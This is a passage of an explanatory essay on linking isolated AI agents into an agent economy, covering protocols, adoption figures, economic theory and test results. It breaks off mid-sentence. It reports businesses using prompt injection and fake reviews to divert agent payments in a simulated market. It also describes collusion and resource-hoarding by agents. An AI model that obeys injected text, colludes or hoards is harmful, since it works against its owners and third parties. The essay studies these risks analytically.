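# Opening isolated AI agents into a connected economy: the case for it and the risks

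## What are siloed AI agents, and what would an agent economy be?

An AI agent is a software system that uses tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment account, to act on someone's behalf. A large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, usually chooses which tools to use. The line between an agent and an ordinary AI system is blurry, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues acknowledge in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They mostly use "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and they call the person or organisation an agent acts for its "principal".

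Most AI agents are now siloed, meaning they deal only with their own company's services or with a fixed set of partners that a developer chose. Some researchers want to connect them so that agents with different owners can find, pay and work for one another. The resulting linked markets would be an agent economy. One proposal for connecting them is the Agent Network, by the machine-learning researcher Mihaela van der Schaar. Parts of an agent economy already exist, though fewer than one might expect from the announcements.

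### Kinds of silo

The clearest example of a siloed agent is a service agent that belongs to one company. Amazon's Rufus answers questions about products and past orders on Amazon. Expedia's Romie builds travel itineraries from a customer's emails and group chats. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft Research point out in *The Agentic Economy* (2025) that neither offered an interface for other agents, so a person still had to talk to each one directly.

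General-purpose agents that operate websites are only a partial way out. They read the screen, click and type as a person would, so in principle they can use any site. But if a business has no agent, only pages made for people, those pages limit what anyone can ask. Rothschild and colleagues give the example of a caterer whose products are highly customisable but whose website has only a basic contact form, so a human has to follow up later on any unusual request. Businesses may also object to these agents. A site funded by advertising gains little from a visitor that ignores advertisements. Since February 20, 2026, eBay's user agreement has banned outside agents that buy autonomously for consumers, according to EMARKETER's *Mastercard Trends & Statistics* page.

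Agents that work in teams can also be isolated. Frameworks such as CrewAI and MetaGPT let a developer assemble several agents with set roles, often under an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides the task and assigns the parts. These agents talk to one another, but they can't find new partners. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of three decades of agent research, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues class the way agents find partners in both frameworks as static.

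### The same trip, siloed and connected

Suppose someone is going to a conference abroad and needs a flight, a hotel and a train from the airport. With service agents, the traveller asks a travel company's agent for the flight and hotel, then opens the railway's app and enters the dates again. If the flight is rescheduled, the traveller has to notice that the train no longer fits. An agent that clicks through websites can take over the typing, but it can only request what the forms allow. A fixed team of agents works well as long as its developer foresaw every leg, but if the last leg is a ferry and nobody built a ferry agent, the team can't book it.

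When agents are connected, the traveller's assistant, which has the dates, budget and preferences, looks for agents that represent airlines, hotels and rail operators. It asks them for offers in ordinary language, including requests that don't fit a standard booking form. It can hold the hotel room until the airline's agent confirms a seat, and then pay both. Petrova and colleagues use a similar conference trip to illustrate what agents would have to do on the open internet, where other participants may be competing as well as cooperating.

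*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a holiday booking as an example. Agents A and B, working for two different travellers, want the same accommodation on the same date and negotiate for it with a third agent, C. One traveller mostly wants to be near the beach and the other wants good public transport. A can give way in return for a payment from B in a virtual currency, which A then spends on another request that matters more to its user. If the agents were siloed, A and B would never discover that they could make this trade.

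### Earlier attempts

Researchers in the field of multi-agent systems were already working towards this in the 1990s. They designed languages for programs to negotiate in, first KQML and then the Agent Communication Language of FIPA, a standards body founded in 1996. Every FIPA message was a typed act, such as a request or a statement of fact, with formal conditions attached, and a central directory listed the services that agents offered. JADE, the most widely used software of this kind, supported groups of agents that negotiated contracts. These systems did not spread to the open web. FIPA's system was elaborate and had to keep track of long conversations, whereas the web favoured simple, self-contained requests. Experiments also showed that even agents that followed the standards needed additional agreements before they could work together.

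The Semantic Web, which Tim Berners-Lee and two co-authors proposed in 2001, focused on data instead. If websites labelled their contents in a shared formal vocabulary, fairly simple agents could reason over them. The standard example was personal agents arranging a medical appointment. By 2006 Berners-Lee and colleagues conceded that the idea was largely unrealised.

Petrova and colleagues give two different explanations for these failures. One is that the agents were too weak to do anything valuable enough to justify the standards, and the other is that nobody had a reason to pay for all the labelling. Language models address the first problem because they can read an ordinary description of a service without formal labels, though nothing proves that a model's reading matches what the author meant. They don't address the second, which is why payment is so important in the discussion below.

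In AI safety, Eric Drexler proposed a related idea in 2019 called AI services, in which general capability comes from many systems that each perform a bounded task, rather than from one all-purpose agent. Hammond and colleagues list it among a growing number of proposals for safer AI that implicitly involve multiple agents, although most safety research still studies one system at a time.

### What the new protocols connect

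A protocol is a shared set of rules for messages that lets separately built agents and tools work together. The two that matter most now are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 to connect agents to each other.

MCP's main attraction is that it reduces the work of connecting applications to tools. Without a shared standard, connecting M applications to N tools takes M × N custom connectors. With one, each application and each tool implements the standard once, for a total of M + N implementations. For 10 applications and 50 tools, that is 60 implementations instead of 500 connectors. The owner of a tool or database runs a small program, called a server, that lists the data, ready-made prompts, and functions it offers. The agent's application connects to the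 server, and the model selects which function to use based on the descriptions.

A2A has to handle a harder case, because a hotel's agent isn't a function with fixed inputs. It may need to come back with a question. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The hotel publishes an agent card, a structured file at a standard location on its website. The card contains a description of what the agent can do, the address for reaching it, and how a caller must prove its identity.
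2. The traveller's assistant reads the card and decides whether the agent looks suitable.
3. The assistant sends a task, which gets its own identifier and moves through states such as "submitted", "in progress", "awaiting input" and "completed". A task can run for minutes or hours.
4. The hotel's agent returns its result, without either side opening its internal memory to the other.

The first stable version of A2A added signed cards, so a reader can check cryptographically who issued a card. The signature doesn't show whether the hotel's agent is good at booking rooms. Cards also don't help an assistant that doesn't know where to look, because A2A assumes the caller already has the address and includes no marketplace, as Petrova and colleagues observe.

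### How much of this is in use

Reported adoption of A2A has been fast. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that its supporters grew from just over 50 organisations to more than 150 in its first year, and Microsoft and Amazon built it into their cloud services. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), the stable version came out in March 2026 and companies use A2A in supply chains, finance and phones. Huawei uses it between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside apps. The Chinese messaging app WeChat is adopting it so that phone assistants can start messages and calls.

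MCP is further along. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* counted more than 10,000 active public servers when the company gave the protocol to that foundation in December 2025. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026), McCaffrey, one of the protocol's maintainers, describes the July 2026 revision as the largest since launch. Its main purpose was to help servers handle heavy traffic. Servers needed that help, as tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times the January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

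All of these figures come from organisations that run the protocols or build on them, and "98 times" is hard to interpret without the January number. More importantly, the steepest growth is in agents using tools. The foundation's example is ChatGPT preparing a user for a meeting by checking a calendar, Slack messages, emails and documents. This makes the agent more useful to its user but involves no bargaining with another person's agent. The number of organisations that support A2A is weak evidence of how often agents with different owners hire each other, and none of these sources gives a figure for that.

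Payments are the closest thing to a direct measure. Payment infrastructure is arriving quickly. Mastercard announced Agent Pay in April 2025, Stripe and OpenAI announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol that September, and Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October. More than 60 organisations support AP2, a payment extension to A2A. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported two more large deals in November 2026.

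AI agents still handle few transactions. Hobart-Williams, in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026), reports that Visa has nearly 50 live AI partners and expects to double that number within months, but that its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors the business "remains very small". According to research Mastercard cited in July, agents mediate 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their total value, so the average agent purchase would be about half the size of the average online purchase. Some of those agents presumably dealt with ordinary web shops, so the share of transactions between agents may be even lower.

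Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) found that 48% of online shoppers had used some form of AI for product research. But in PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't* (2026), McInerney says that consumers aren't yet handing agents control of payment. Some forecasts of the market's value reach $5 trillion by 2030 and others are a tiny fraction of that, so nobody seems to know how large it will be.

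### Origin, permeability and who may talk to whom

Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked digital markets where agents transact with one another a "sandbox economy", and they describe such economies by their origin and permeability. Origin is whether somebody designs the markets deliberately or they arise spontaneously as people and companies adopt agents. Permeability is how far events in the agent economy can affect the human economy, and the reverse. A simulated market whose currency nobody can exchange for money would be nearly impermeable, while an agent that buys real hotel rooms with a real bank card is operating in a highly permeable economy.

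The dimensions are independent in principle. A laboratory could design a sealed market to test agents, early proposals for AI sandboxes were designed but permeable, and some separation might arise without design if people and agents found it awkward to trade. Tomašev and colleagues expect that the default will be a spontaneous and highly permeable economy. They concede that, at the extreme, this is just agents taking part in the existing economy, and they keep the word "sandbox" mainly to show that there are alternatives. The payment schemes fit their prediction, since Visa's puts agents directly onto existing card networks. The permeability of the whole economy results from many separate choices, not from a decision by any single company or government, and researchers disagree about how permeable it should be.

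Rothschild and colleagues draw a different distinction, between unscripted and unrestricted interaction. Interaction is unscripted when agents can say anything to each other, rather than filling in predefined fields, and unrestricted when they are allowed to deal with anyone. On today's web, a customer can visit almost any business's site but can say only what the form permits. Agents could easily end up with the opposite problem, able to discuss anything but only with approved partners. In March 2025 Meta launched free service agents for businesses on Facebook and Instagram, and only users of Meta's platforms could reach them.

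Rothschild and colleagues call such an arrangement an agentic walled garden, a closed platform whose owner decides which agents may take part and on what terms. The open alternative is a "web of agents" that any agent can join. Better models and protocols let agents interact without a script, but the companies with the most users still decide which interactions to allow. Wide support for A2A therefore doesn't show which of the two will prevail. Huawei's assistant and the app agents it calls, for example, use an open protocol inside one company's operating system.

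### How groups of agents fail

Connecting agents also creates kinds of failure that a single agent can't have. Hammond and colleagues sort these into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, based on whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. In a demonstration, one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, was trained on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Each rule is sound by itself, but the two are incompatible, and together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

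Conflict arises between agents whose goals overlap only in part. Hammond and colleagues count as conflict any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. In one of their examples, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This serves the user, but if everyone has such an assistant, nobody can get a table. In GovSim, a 2024 test in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

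Collusion is undesirable cooperation between agents at the expense of the people they serve or of third parties. Pricing is the classic case. After German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. The software behind this was far simpler than a language model, and algorithms can learn that collusion is profitable even if no developer intended it.

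More capable models should help with miscoordination, because agents that share a goal and can communicate have every reason to agree on a plan. Hammond and colleagues don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' incentives and may get worse as agents become more capable. Making every agent loyal to its principal isn't enough either, since two loyal agents will still come into conflict if their principals want different things.

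## Why do proponents want agents to trade with one another?

Proponents of an agent economy expect the agents' owners to have different data, skills and goals, and they think trade is a good way to deal with those differences. A siloed agent may be very good at its job, but it can't buy what it lacks from somebody else's agent. Proponents want to connect agents mostly to make that trade possible, so their case is more economic than technical.

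### The Agent Network

Van der Schaar's *The Agent Network* presents one of the fullest versions of the vision. She argues that silos leave agents little room to make strategic decisions or take part in economic exchange. She wants millions of agents, belonging to individuals, companies and public institutions, to find one another and trade on a single shared network. Some would be personal assistants, and others would be "super-agents" representing a large corporation or a national health system. Companies could still run private networks alongside the shared one.

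She models the Agent Network on the internet, whose protocols let billions of devices communicate without controlling what happens inside each one. The network would likewise supply rules and procedures in four layers and leave all learning and decision-making to the agents and their human owners.

Suppose a traveller needs a ferry, and none of the agents that usually work with their assistant can book one. The discovery and communication layer would let the assistant find a ferry company's agent. Agents would publish their skills and current availability in a common format, prove their identity and exchange encrypted messages. They could also agree whether to use ordinary language or a technical vocabulary. A2A's agent cards already do part of this, but they don't provide the search.

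The next layer is for reaching deals. Van der Schaar calls it the game-theoretic layer, after the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It would supply standard procedures for bargaining, auctions, contracts and coalitions, along with reputation records and mediation, but it wouldn't determine how much an agent bids. The ferry company's agent might auction its last cabins, or several travellers' assistants might form a coalition to ask for a group fare.

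The execution layer would then help the agents carry out the deal. It covers how they hand over tasks and results, handle steps that depend on one another, and change plans. If a storm delays the ferry, the ferry company's agent could report the delay and the assistant could renegotiate the hotel dates. Finally, the governance layer would provide rules and tools for audits, privacy, intellectual property, legal compliance and disputes, such as whether the ferry company owes a refund.

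The execution layer would provide the main defence against accidents by monitoring agents, detecting faults and switching to fallback procedures. Van der Schaar expects that isolating failures in this way will stop them from cascading from one agent to others. The governance layer would monitor compliance and report problems, but it "does not itself police" the network. Human operators or designated oversight agents would decide how to respond to violations.

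These protections depend on details that she leaves open. An agent that stops responding is easy to detect, but one that passes on the wrong departure time appears to be working normally, and others may have booked hotels around it before anyone notices. She keeps enforcement out of the infrastructure because this preserves the agents' autonomy, but safety then depends on a body with the authority to act on reports quickly enough, and she doesn't name one. Her description is also slightly inconsistent, because elsewhere she says that governance mechanisms would carry out corrective measures.

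Van der Schaar predicts breakthroughs that no agent could achieve alone, but she says more about how the network would work than about why anyone would gain from it. Economists have given more specific reasons.

### Cheaper deals

In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market costs something. A buyer has to find a seller, learn prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the seller keeps to it. Economists call the costs of this work transaction costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) observe that AI agents could do this kind of work very cheaply.

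Much of the effort in a transaction goes into communication. Rothschild and colleagues give the example of a woman who might prefer a new tax preparer but hesitates to switch because she would have to explain her finances again. An online form doesn't help much, since she still has to fill it in. If her assistant already knows her finances and can explain them to ten tax preparers' agents, switching takes her almost no effort, and her current preparer has to compete to keep her.

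Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to bring two kinds of benefit, by taking over work that people already do to arrange deals and by making some deals worthwhile that nobody would have bothered with before. As an invented example, suppose ten possible trades are worth $1, $2 and so on up to $10 to the people involved. If arranging a trade costs $6, only the four worth $7 or more are worth making, and the net gain is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = $10. If agents cut the cost to $1, nine trades are worth making, and the net gain is 1 + 2 + … + 9 = $45. Of the extra $35, $20 comes from saving $5 on each of the four original trades, and $15 from the five new ones.

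These sums leave out everyone who isn't a party to the trades. Suppose the four original trades harmed nobody, but each of the nine that agents arrange harms outsiders. The $35 advantage vanishes once that harm averages 35 ÷ 9, or about $3.90, per trade. The traders would still have no reason to stop, because they gain $45 between them. If they had to pay for the harm, each trade would cost them $4.90, so they would make only the six worth $5 or more.

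| | Trades made | Gain after arranging costs | Harm to outsiders | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging costs $6, no harm | 4 | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
| Arranging costs $1, no harm | 9 | $45.00 | $0 | $45.00 |
| Arranging costs $1, harm of $3.90 per trade | 9 | $45.00 | $35.10 | $9.90 |
| The same, but traders pay for the harm | 6 | $39.00 | $23.40 | $15.60 |

The break-even point depends on how much the slower market already harmed outsiders. If the four original trades had caused the same harm per trade all along, only five trades' worth of harm would be new, and the advantage would last until the harm reached $7 per trade.

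Job applications are a realistic case. If an agent can write a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, each applicant may sensibly apply everywhere. Shahidi and colleagues point out that employers then have to screen many more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. They also describe an early attempt to make agents pay for the burden they impose. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, has introduced a feature that lets website owners charge agents for crawling their sites. Web requests are easy to count and bill, but it would be much harder to work out how much two agents owe a third party whom their trade harmed indirectly.

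Very small trades may eventually matter more than large ones. Rothschild suggests in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place* that agents could buy and sell content for less than a cent, in trades too small to ever be worth a person's attention. For example, a newspaper's agent could assemble an article with only what a particular reader doesn't already know, and the reader's assistant could pay for just those pieces. Rothschild and colleagues note that publishers generally won't let others reuse their work without compensation, so tiny payments could open up material that agents can't use now.

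All of this assumes that an agent knows what its owner wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, agree that agents acting as personal shoppers would bring real markets closer to the frictionless ones in economics textbooks. But people can't specify their preferences completely, so agents will sometimes buy the wrong thing. In a large market, these mistakes would roughly cancel out if they were random and independent, but if many agents made similar mistakes, perhaps because they favoured the same marketplace, prices would be distorted as well as individual purchases.

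Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited pool of possible partners on people's behalf. When enough characteristics matter, even small errors in how the clones represent people lead to worse matches than a person would get by meeting just two candidates face to face. Delegation should therefore help most where people's wants are simple. For example, an agent can more easily act for someone selling a house than for someone buying one because, as Shahidi and colleagues observe, the seller cares mainly about price and speed, while the buyer also cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and much else.

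### Specialists and other people's property

Trade also lets agents specialise. One agent might answer a user's question with help from a second, which relied on a third. Tomašev and colleagues propose that credit and payment for the answer should flow back along the chain according to how useful each agent's contribution was. An agent that does one thing unusually well could then charge more for it, which gives its developer a reason to keep improving it. This works only if the market can trace each contribution, which gets harder as the chains get longer.

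Cost is another reason to specialise. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that the most advanced general models are too expensive for most tasks, which is why businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. They give the example of a financial report. One agent plans the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. The group can produce a report that none of its members could produce alone. (The paper's main worry is that a large enough network might acquire general intelligence in the same way.)

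The example illustrates specialisation well, but it is a weak argument for an open market because one company could own all four agents. The specialists' cost advantage also may not last. The same paper suggests that specialists could still be slightly cheaper even if general models became much cheaper, but a slight saving won't always cover the cost of finding a specialist and checking its work.

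Access to things that other people own is a stronger reason to trade. A research agent might need a company's simulator or a public body's data, and however capable it is, it has to get permission and probably pay. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to how funders allocate research money, except that agents could do it much faster and in much smaller amounts. They also imagine that a robot, which can be in only one place at a time, might pay another robot to do a job elsewhere. The second robot might then pay an online agent that has information about where the other robots are to check whether the price is fair.

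The internet isn't well set up for purchases by AI agents. In *Beyond the Sum*, Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) imagine an entrepreneur called Sam who has built a marketing dashboard and needs a domain name, cloud servers, analytics and payment processing to sell it online. Each supplier expects a person to browse its website, create an account and verify their identity, and often to enter card details. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino think these steps, more than any lack of ability, keep agents from taking part in digital markets.

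### Could one firm do all of this?

A sceptic can accept these benefits and still doubt that they require an open market. One strong model could do every specialist's job, or one firm could run its own team of agents, without having to negotiate with strangers or decide whether to trust them. Some test results support this doubt. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that, in four environments with several users, giving each user a separate agent often worked less well than using a single coordinator.

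Hadfield and Koh connect the objection with an old puzzle about firms. Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the prospect of monopoly profit gives firms a reason to expand without limit, so something must be stopping them. The usual explanations are that people communicate slowly, know things they can't easily put into words, and sometimes shirk. AI agents may have much less trouble with these problems. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, falling coordination costs eventually cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. This is a problem for proponents of an agent economy, because low coordination costs are also their main argument for markets.

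Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turn the objection into a formal argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They start from Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that central planning can't work because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot, and much of it is hard to put into words. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Managers who own their cafés still have them if they fall out with headquarters, so they have more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. Central ownership weakens that incentive but makes it easier to coordinate the cafés.

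The answer depends on two numbers. λ measures how much more valuable effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, and λ = 1 means no improvement. α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much of the value of a manager's effort would remain if the manager had to work without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more value if

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, for example, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable to guarantee this result.

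The formula applies only if headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it can't, the model gives the opposite answer, and the managers should own the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is removing that obstacle by turning know-how into data that a company can store and copy. They also expect AI to increase the number of cafés that headquarters can handle. With N similar managers and a headquarters that can keep track of only K cafés, the condition becomes

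λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 6.2 if headquarters can keep track of two cafés, but only about 1.24 if it can keep track of all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's historical examples fit the theory, although several predate modern AI. In the 1980s, for example, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system to instruct each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasise and when to hand out free samples.

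Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also flow outwards from the centre. Staff at a chain's headquarters know a great deal about marketing and supply chains, and a café owner who could get the same skills from AI might no longer need the chain. He points to Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which give small sellers advanced logistics and payment tools but leave business decisions to the sellers. His argument depends on AI being widely available. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outwards like this but expect centralisation to prevail when the parts of a business depend heavily on one another.

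For an individual company, the choice may come down to arithmetic. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), a paper on legal services, gives a simple rule. Suppose doing a type of legal work in-house has a fixed annual cost F and a further cost c for each piece of work, while an outside firm charges a higher price p for each piece. Doing the work in-house pays if the company needs at least

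q* = F ÷ (p − c)

pieces a year. With invented figures of F = $60,000, c = $200 and p = $500, the threshold is 200 contracts a year. If AI halves both in-house costs, it falls to 75, so more companies should do the work themselves. But if AI also lets outside firms cut their price to $150, the threshold rises to 600. AI can therefore move work into companies or out of them, depending on whose costs fall faster.

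Some economists still expect AI, on balance, to favour markets over firms. *Going Headless?* (2026) argues that customers used to buy services in bundles because combining separate ones was so much trouble, and that agents can now combine them. *The Headless Firm* (2026) also predicts smaller firms, but not in every case. For example, a company whose records sit in one supplier's system may find it too costly to leave. Lower transaction costs don't by themselves guarantee a shift to markets, because AI also lowers the cost of coordinating work inside firms.

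### Why rival owners stay separate

The best reply to the sceptic is that even a more capable model would need permission to read a hospital's records or give away a hotel's last room. Whoever controls them may have good reasons not to hand them over to a central system.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's case for centralisation depends on knowledge reaching headquarters. AI may make it easier to copy what people know, but it doesn't give a rival any reason to share it. A hotel may already have its booking forecasts in a spreadsheet, but it still won't send them to a competitor. Zhao (2026), in *SYLVA*, builds a test market on this assumption. Providers keep their prompts and code confidential, and private local rules, such as tariffs on medical devices, change without notice. A model working alone never got an invoice right to within five cents. It had no access to the current rules, so its failure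 follows from the set-up, and the test illustrates the argument more than it supports it.

The argument from private data is the weaker half of the reply, because owners do sell, either by licensing their data or by selling the whole company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that "add-on" deals, in which private-equity investors buy a company to combine it with one they already own, grew from 43% of buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% by 2020. They acknowledge that competition law and privacy rules put some limits on such sales.

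Conflicting interests are much harder to merge. When two travellers want the same room, or a buyer and a seller disagree about the price, a single agent acting for both sides has to decide whom to favour. Rothschild observes that a chatbot on a company's website serves the company's interests even when it seems to be helping the customer, and he expects consumers to eventually have their own agents. Shahidi and colleagues call the company's version a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. It may work more smoothly on the company's platform than an outside agent would, but it may also steer people towards whatever the company wants to sell.

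A neutral coordinator could settle some of these conflicts if everyone accepted its decisions, but even that isn't always possible. Tomašev and colleagues cite a traffic-control problem in which a central planner directing most of the vehicles can't find a strategy that both gives every participant a reason to take part and holds up against competition. In that case, only decentralised competition produces the best result for everyone. This is one special case, so it doesn't show that markets usually do better.

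Agents with different owners have a reason to deal with one another even if they run on the same model. One strong model could power both the traveller's agent and the hotel's, with separate instructions and private data for each. The agents also don't need a market that anyone can join. Two companies that trade every week could link their agents under an ordinary contract and get most of the benefit without admitting strangers. An open network adds most when someone needs a partner that nobody foresaw, for example if the traveller suddenly has to book a ferry.

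## Have connected agents produced better results in tests?

Supporters of an agent economy often conflate three claims: that several agents do better than one, that agents with different owners can trade well, and that an open economy would make people better off overall. Tests support the claim about teams for some tasks and contradict it for others. The evidence that agents can trade well is encouraging but comes mostly from small or simulated markets. Researchers have barely tested the claim about overall welfare.

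### Markets run by agents

Microsoft researchers built one of the fullest tests of a market with agents on both sides. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where assistants buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The larger version had 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, and each business was either a Mexican restaurant or a contractor. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The assistant had to find suitable businesses, ask their agents about prices and features, then accept an offer and pay.

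The researchers scored each purchase by how much the customer gained:

gain = V × F − P

V is the value to the customer of getting everything they asked for, and P is the price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items, so if a plate of flautas costs $11 on average, V is $22. A customer who pays $10 gains $12 if the restaurant has the outdoor seating they wanted and loses $10 if it doesn't.

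The test compared the assistants with simple rules whose results could be calculated. When assistants wrote their own search queries, the leading commercial models did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes but ignored features such as outdoor seating. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. This is some evidence that agents can learn things in conversation that a listing leaves out. But the rules are a weak comparison, since a person who cared about outdoor seating would probably look at a photo or phone the restaurant.

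The assistants did worse with longer lists of search results. In the larger restaurant market, going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. This is a problem for proponents, who expect agents to consider many more sellers than a person would. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could choose from. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but models that contacted more businesses didn't generally choose better.

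The assistants also strongly preferred whichever business replied first, accepting the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed. The preference does no harm when the offers are equally good, but an assistant that doesn't wait will miss a better offer that comes later. Restaurants would then have more reason to speed up their replies than to improve their food.

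Some businesses in the simulation cheated by advertising fake awards or made-up reviews, or by using prompt injection, which means planting text that looks like an instruction to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, but prompt injection often got GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be harder to fool. It is less clear that better models will fix the preference for first offers, because every model had it, including the strongest.

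Nothing in the Magentic Marketplace changes over time, as neither buyers nor sellers learn from earlier deals. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) followed an economy for longer. They put 100 agents in a simulation of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could set prices and pay wages. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks and used Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

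Regmi and colleagues compared quiet runs, in which a tourist arrived every two hours on average, with busy runs, in which tourists arrived 12 times as often, at six an hour. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busy runs, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. But total wages were only 3% higher, which could easily be chance, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. The agents changed about 0.3% of menu prices whether the town was busy or quiet.

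Money given directly to the agents didn't circulate either. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents picked at random, and 13 simulated days later the agents still had 96.7% of it. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

The design of the simulation explains some of this. It made menu prices slow to change, and the agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run. Regmi and colleagues suggest that reminding owners they could raise wages might have changed the result, but they didn't try it. Replacing the Qwen model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome they measured and lowered median wealth by 23%.

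The townspeople had no human owners, so the experiment can't show whether agents serve their owners well. It's more useful as a warning about measurement, because the tourist boom would have looked like a success for the whole town if judged by revenue alone. Short tests can also mislead, since only 21% of agents moved to a different fifth of the wealth distribution within two weeks, but 45% did within 12.

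In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees had Claude agents trade real personal belongings for them for a week in December 2025. Each employee got a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for items ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls, and the employees met afterwards to swap the goods.

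Participants seemed happy with the results. They rated the deals at around 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had matched his tastes so closely, but the purchase also illustrates Hadfield and Koh's point that people never tell an agent everything it needs to know.

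Of these three experiments, Project Deal gives the most direct evidence that agents can trade for different owners. It doesn't show whether agents trade better than people, because Anthropic didn't run the same market with employees haggling for themselves. The market was also unusually friendly, since the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, their employer supplied the money, and every agent was a version of Claude.

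### When does a team beat a single agent?

Agents can also help one another without trading, by working on a task as a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. The second had an orchestrator, the third debated as equals, and the fourth did some of both. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps.

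| Task | One agent's average score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +81% in finance means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change over all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

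Whether the work divides naturally seems to explain the extremes. In the finance tasks, one agent could read company filings while others looked at news and operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences of steps. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting it. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall, so it spent much of its effort on messages about steps that were barely necessary. The financial report that Tomašev and colleagues use to illustrate specialisation is therefore close to a best case for using several agents.

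Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb, which is that teams stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. It comes from a statistical model fitted to their results, in which the effect of adding agents is roughly

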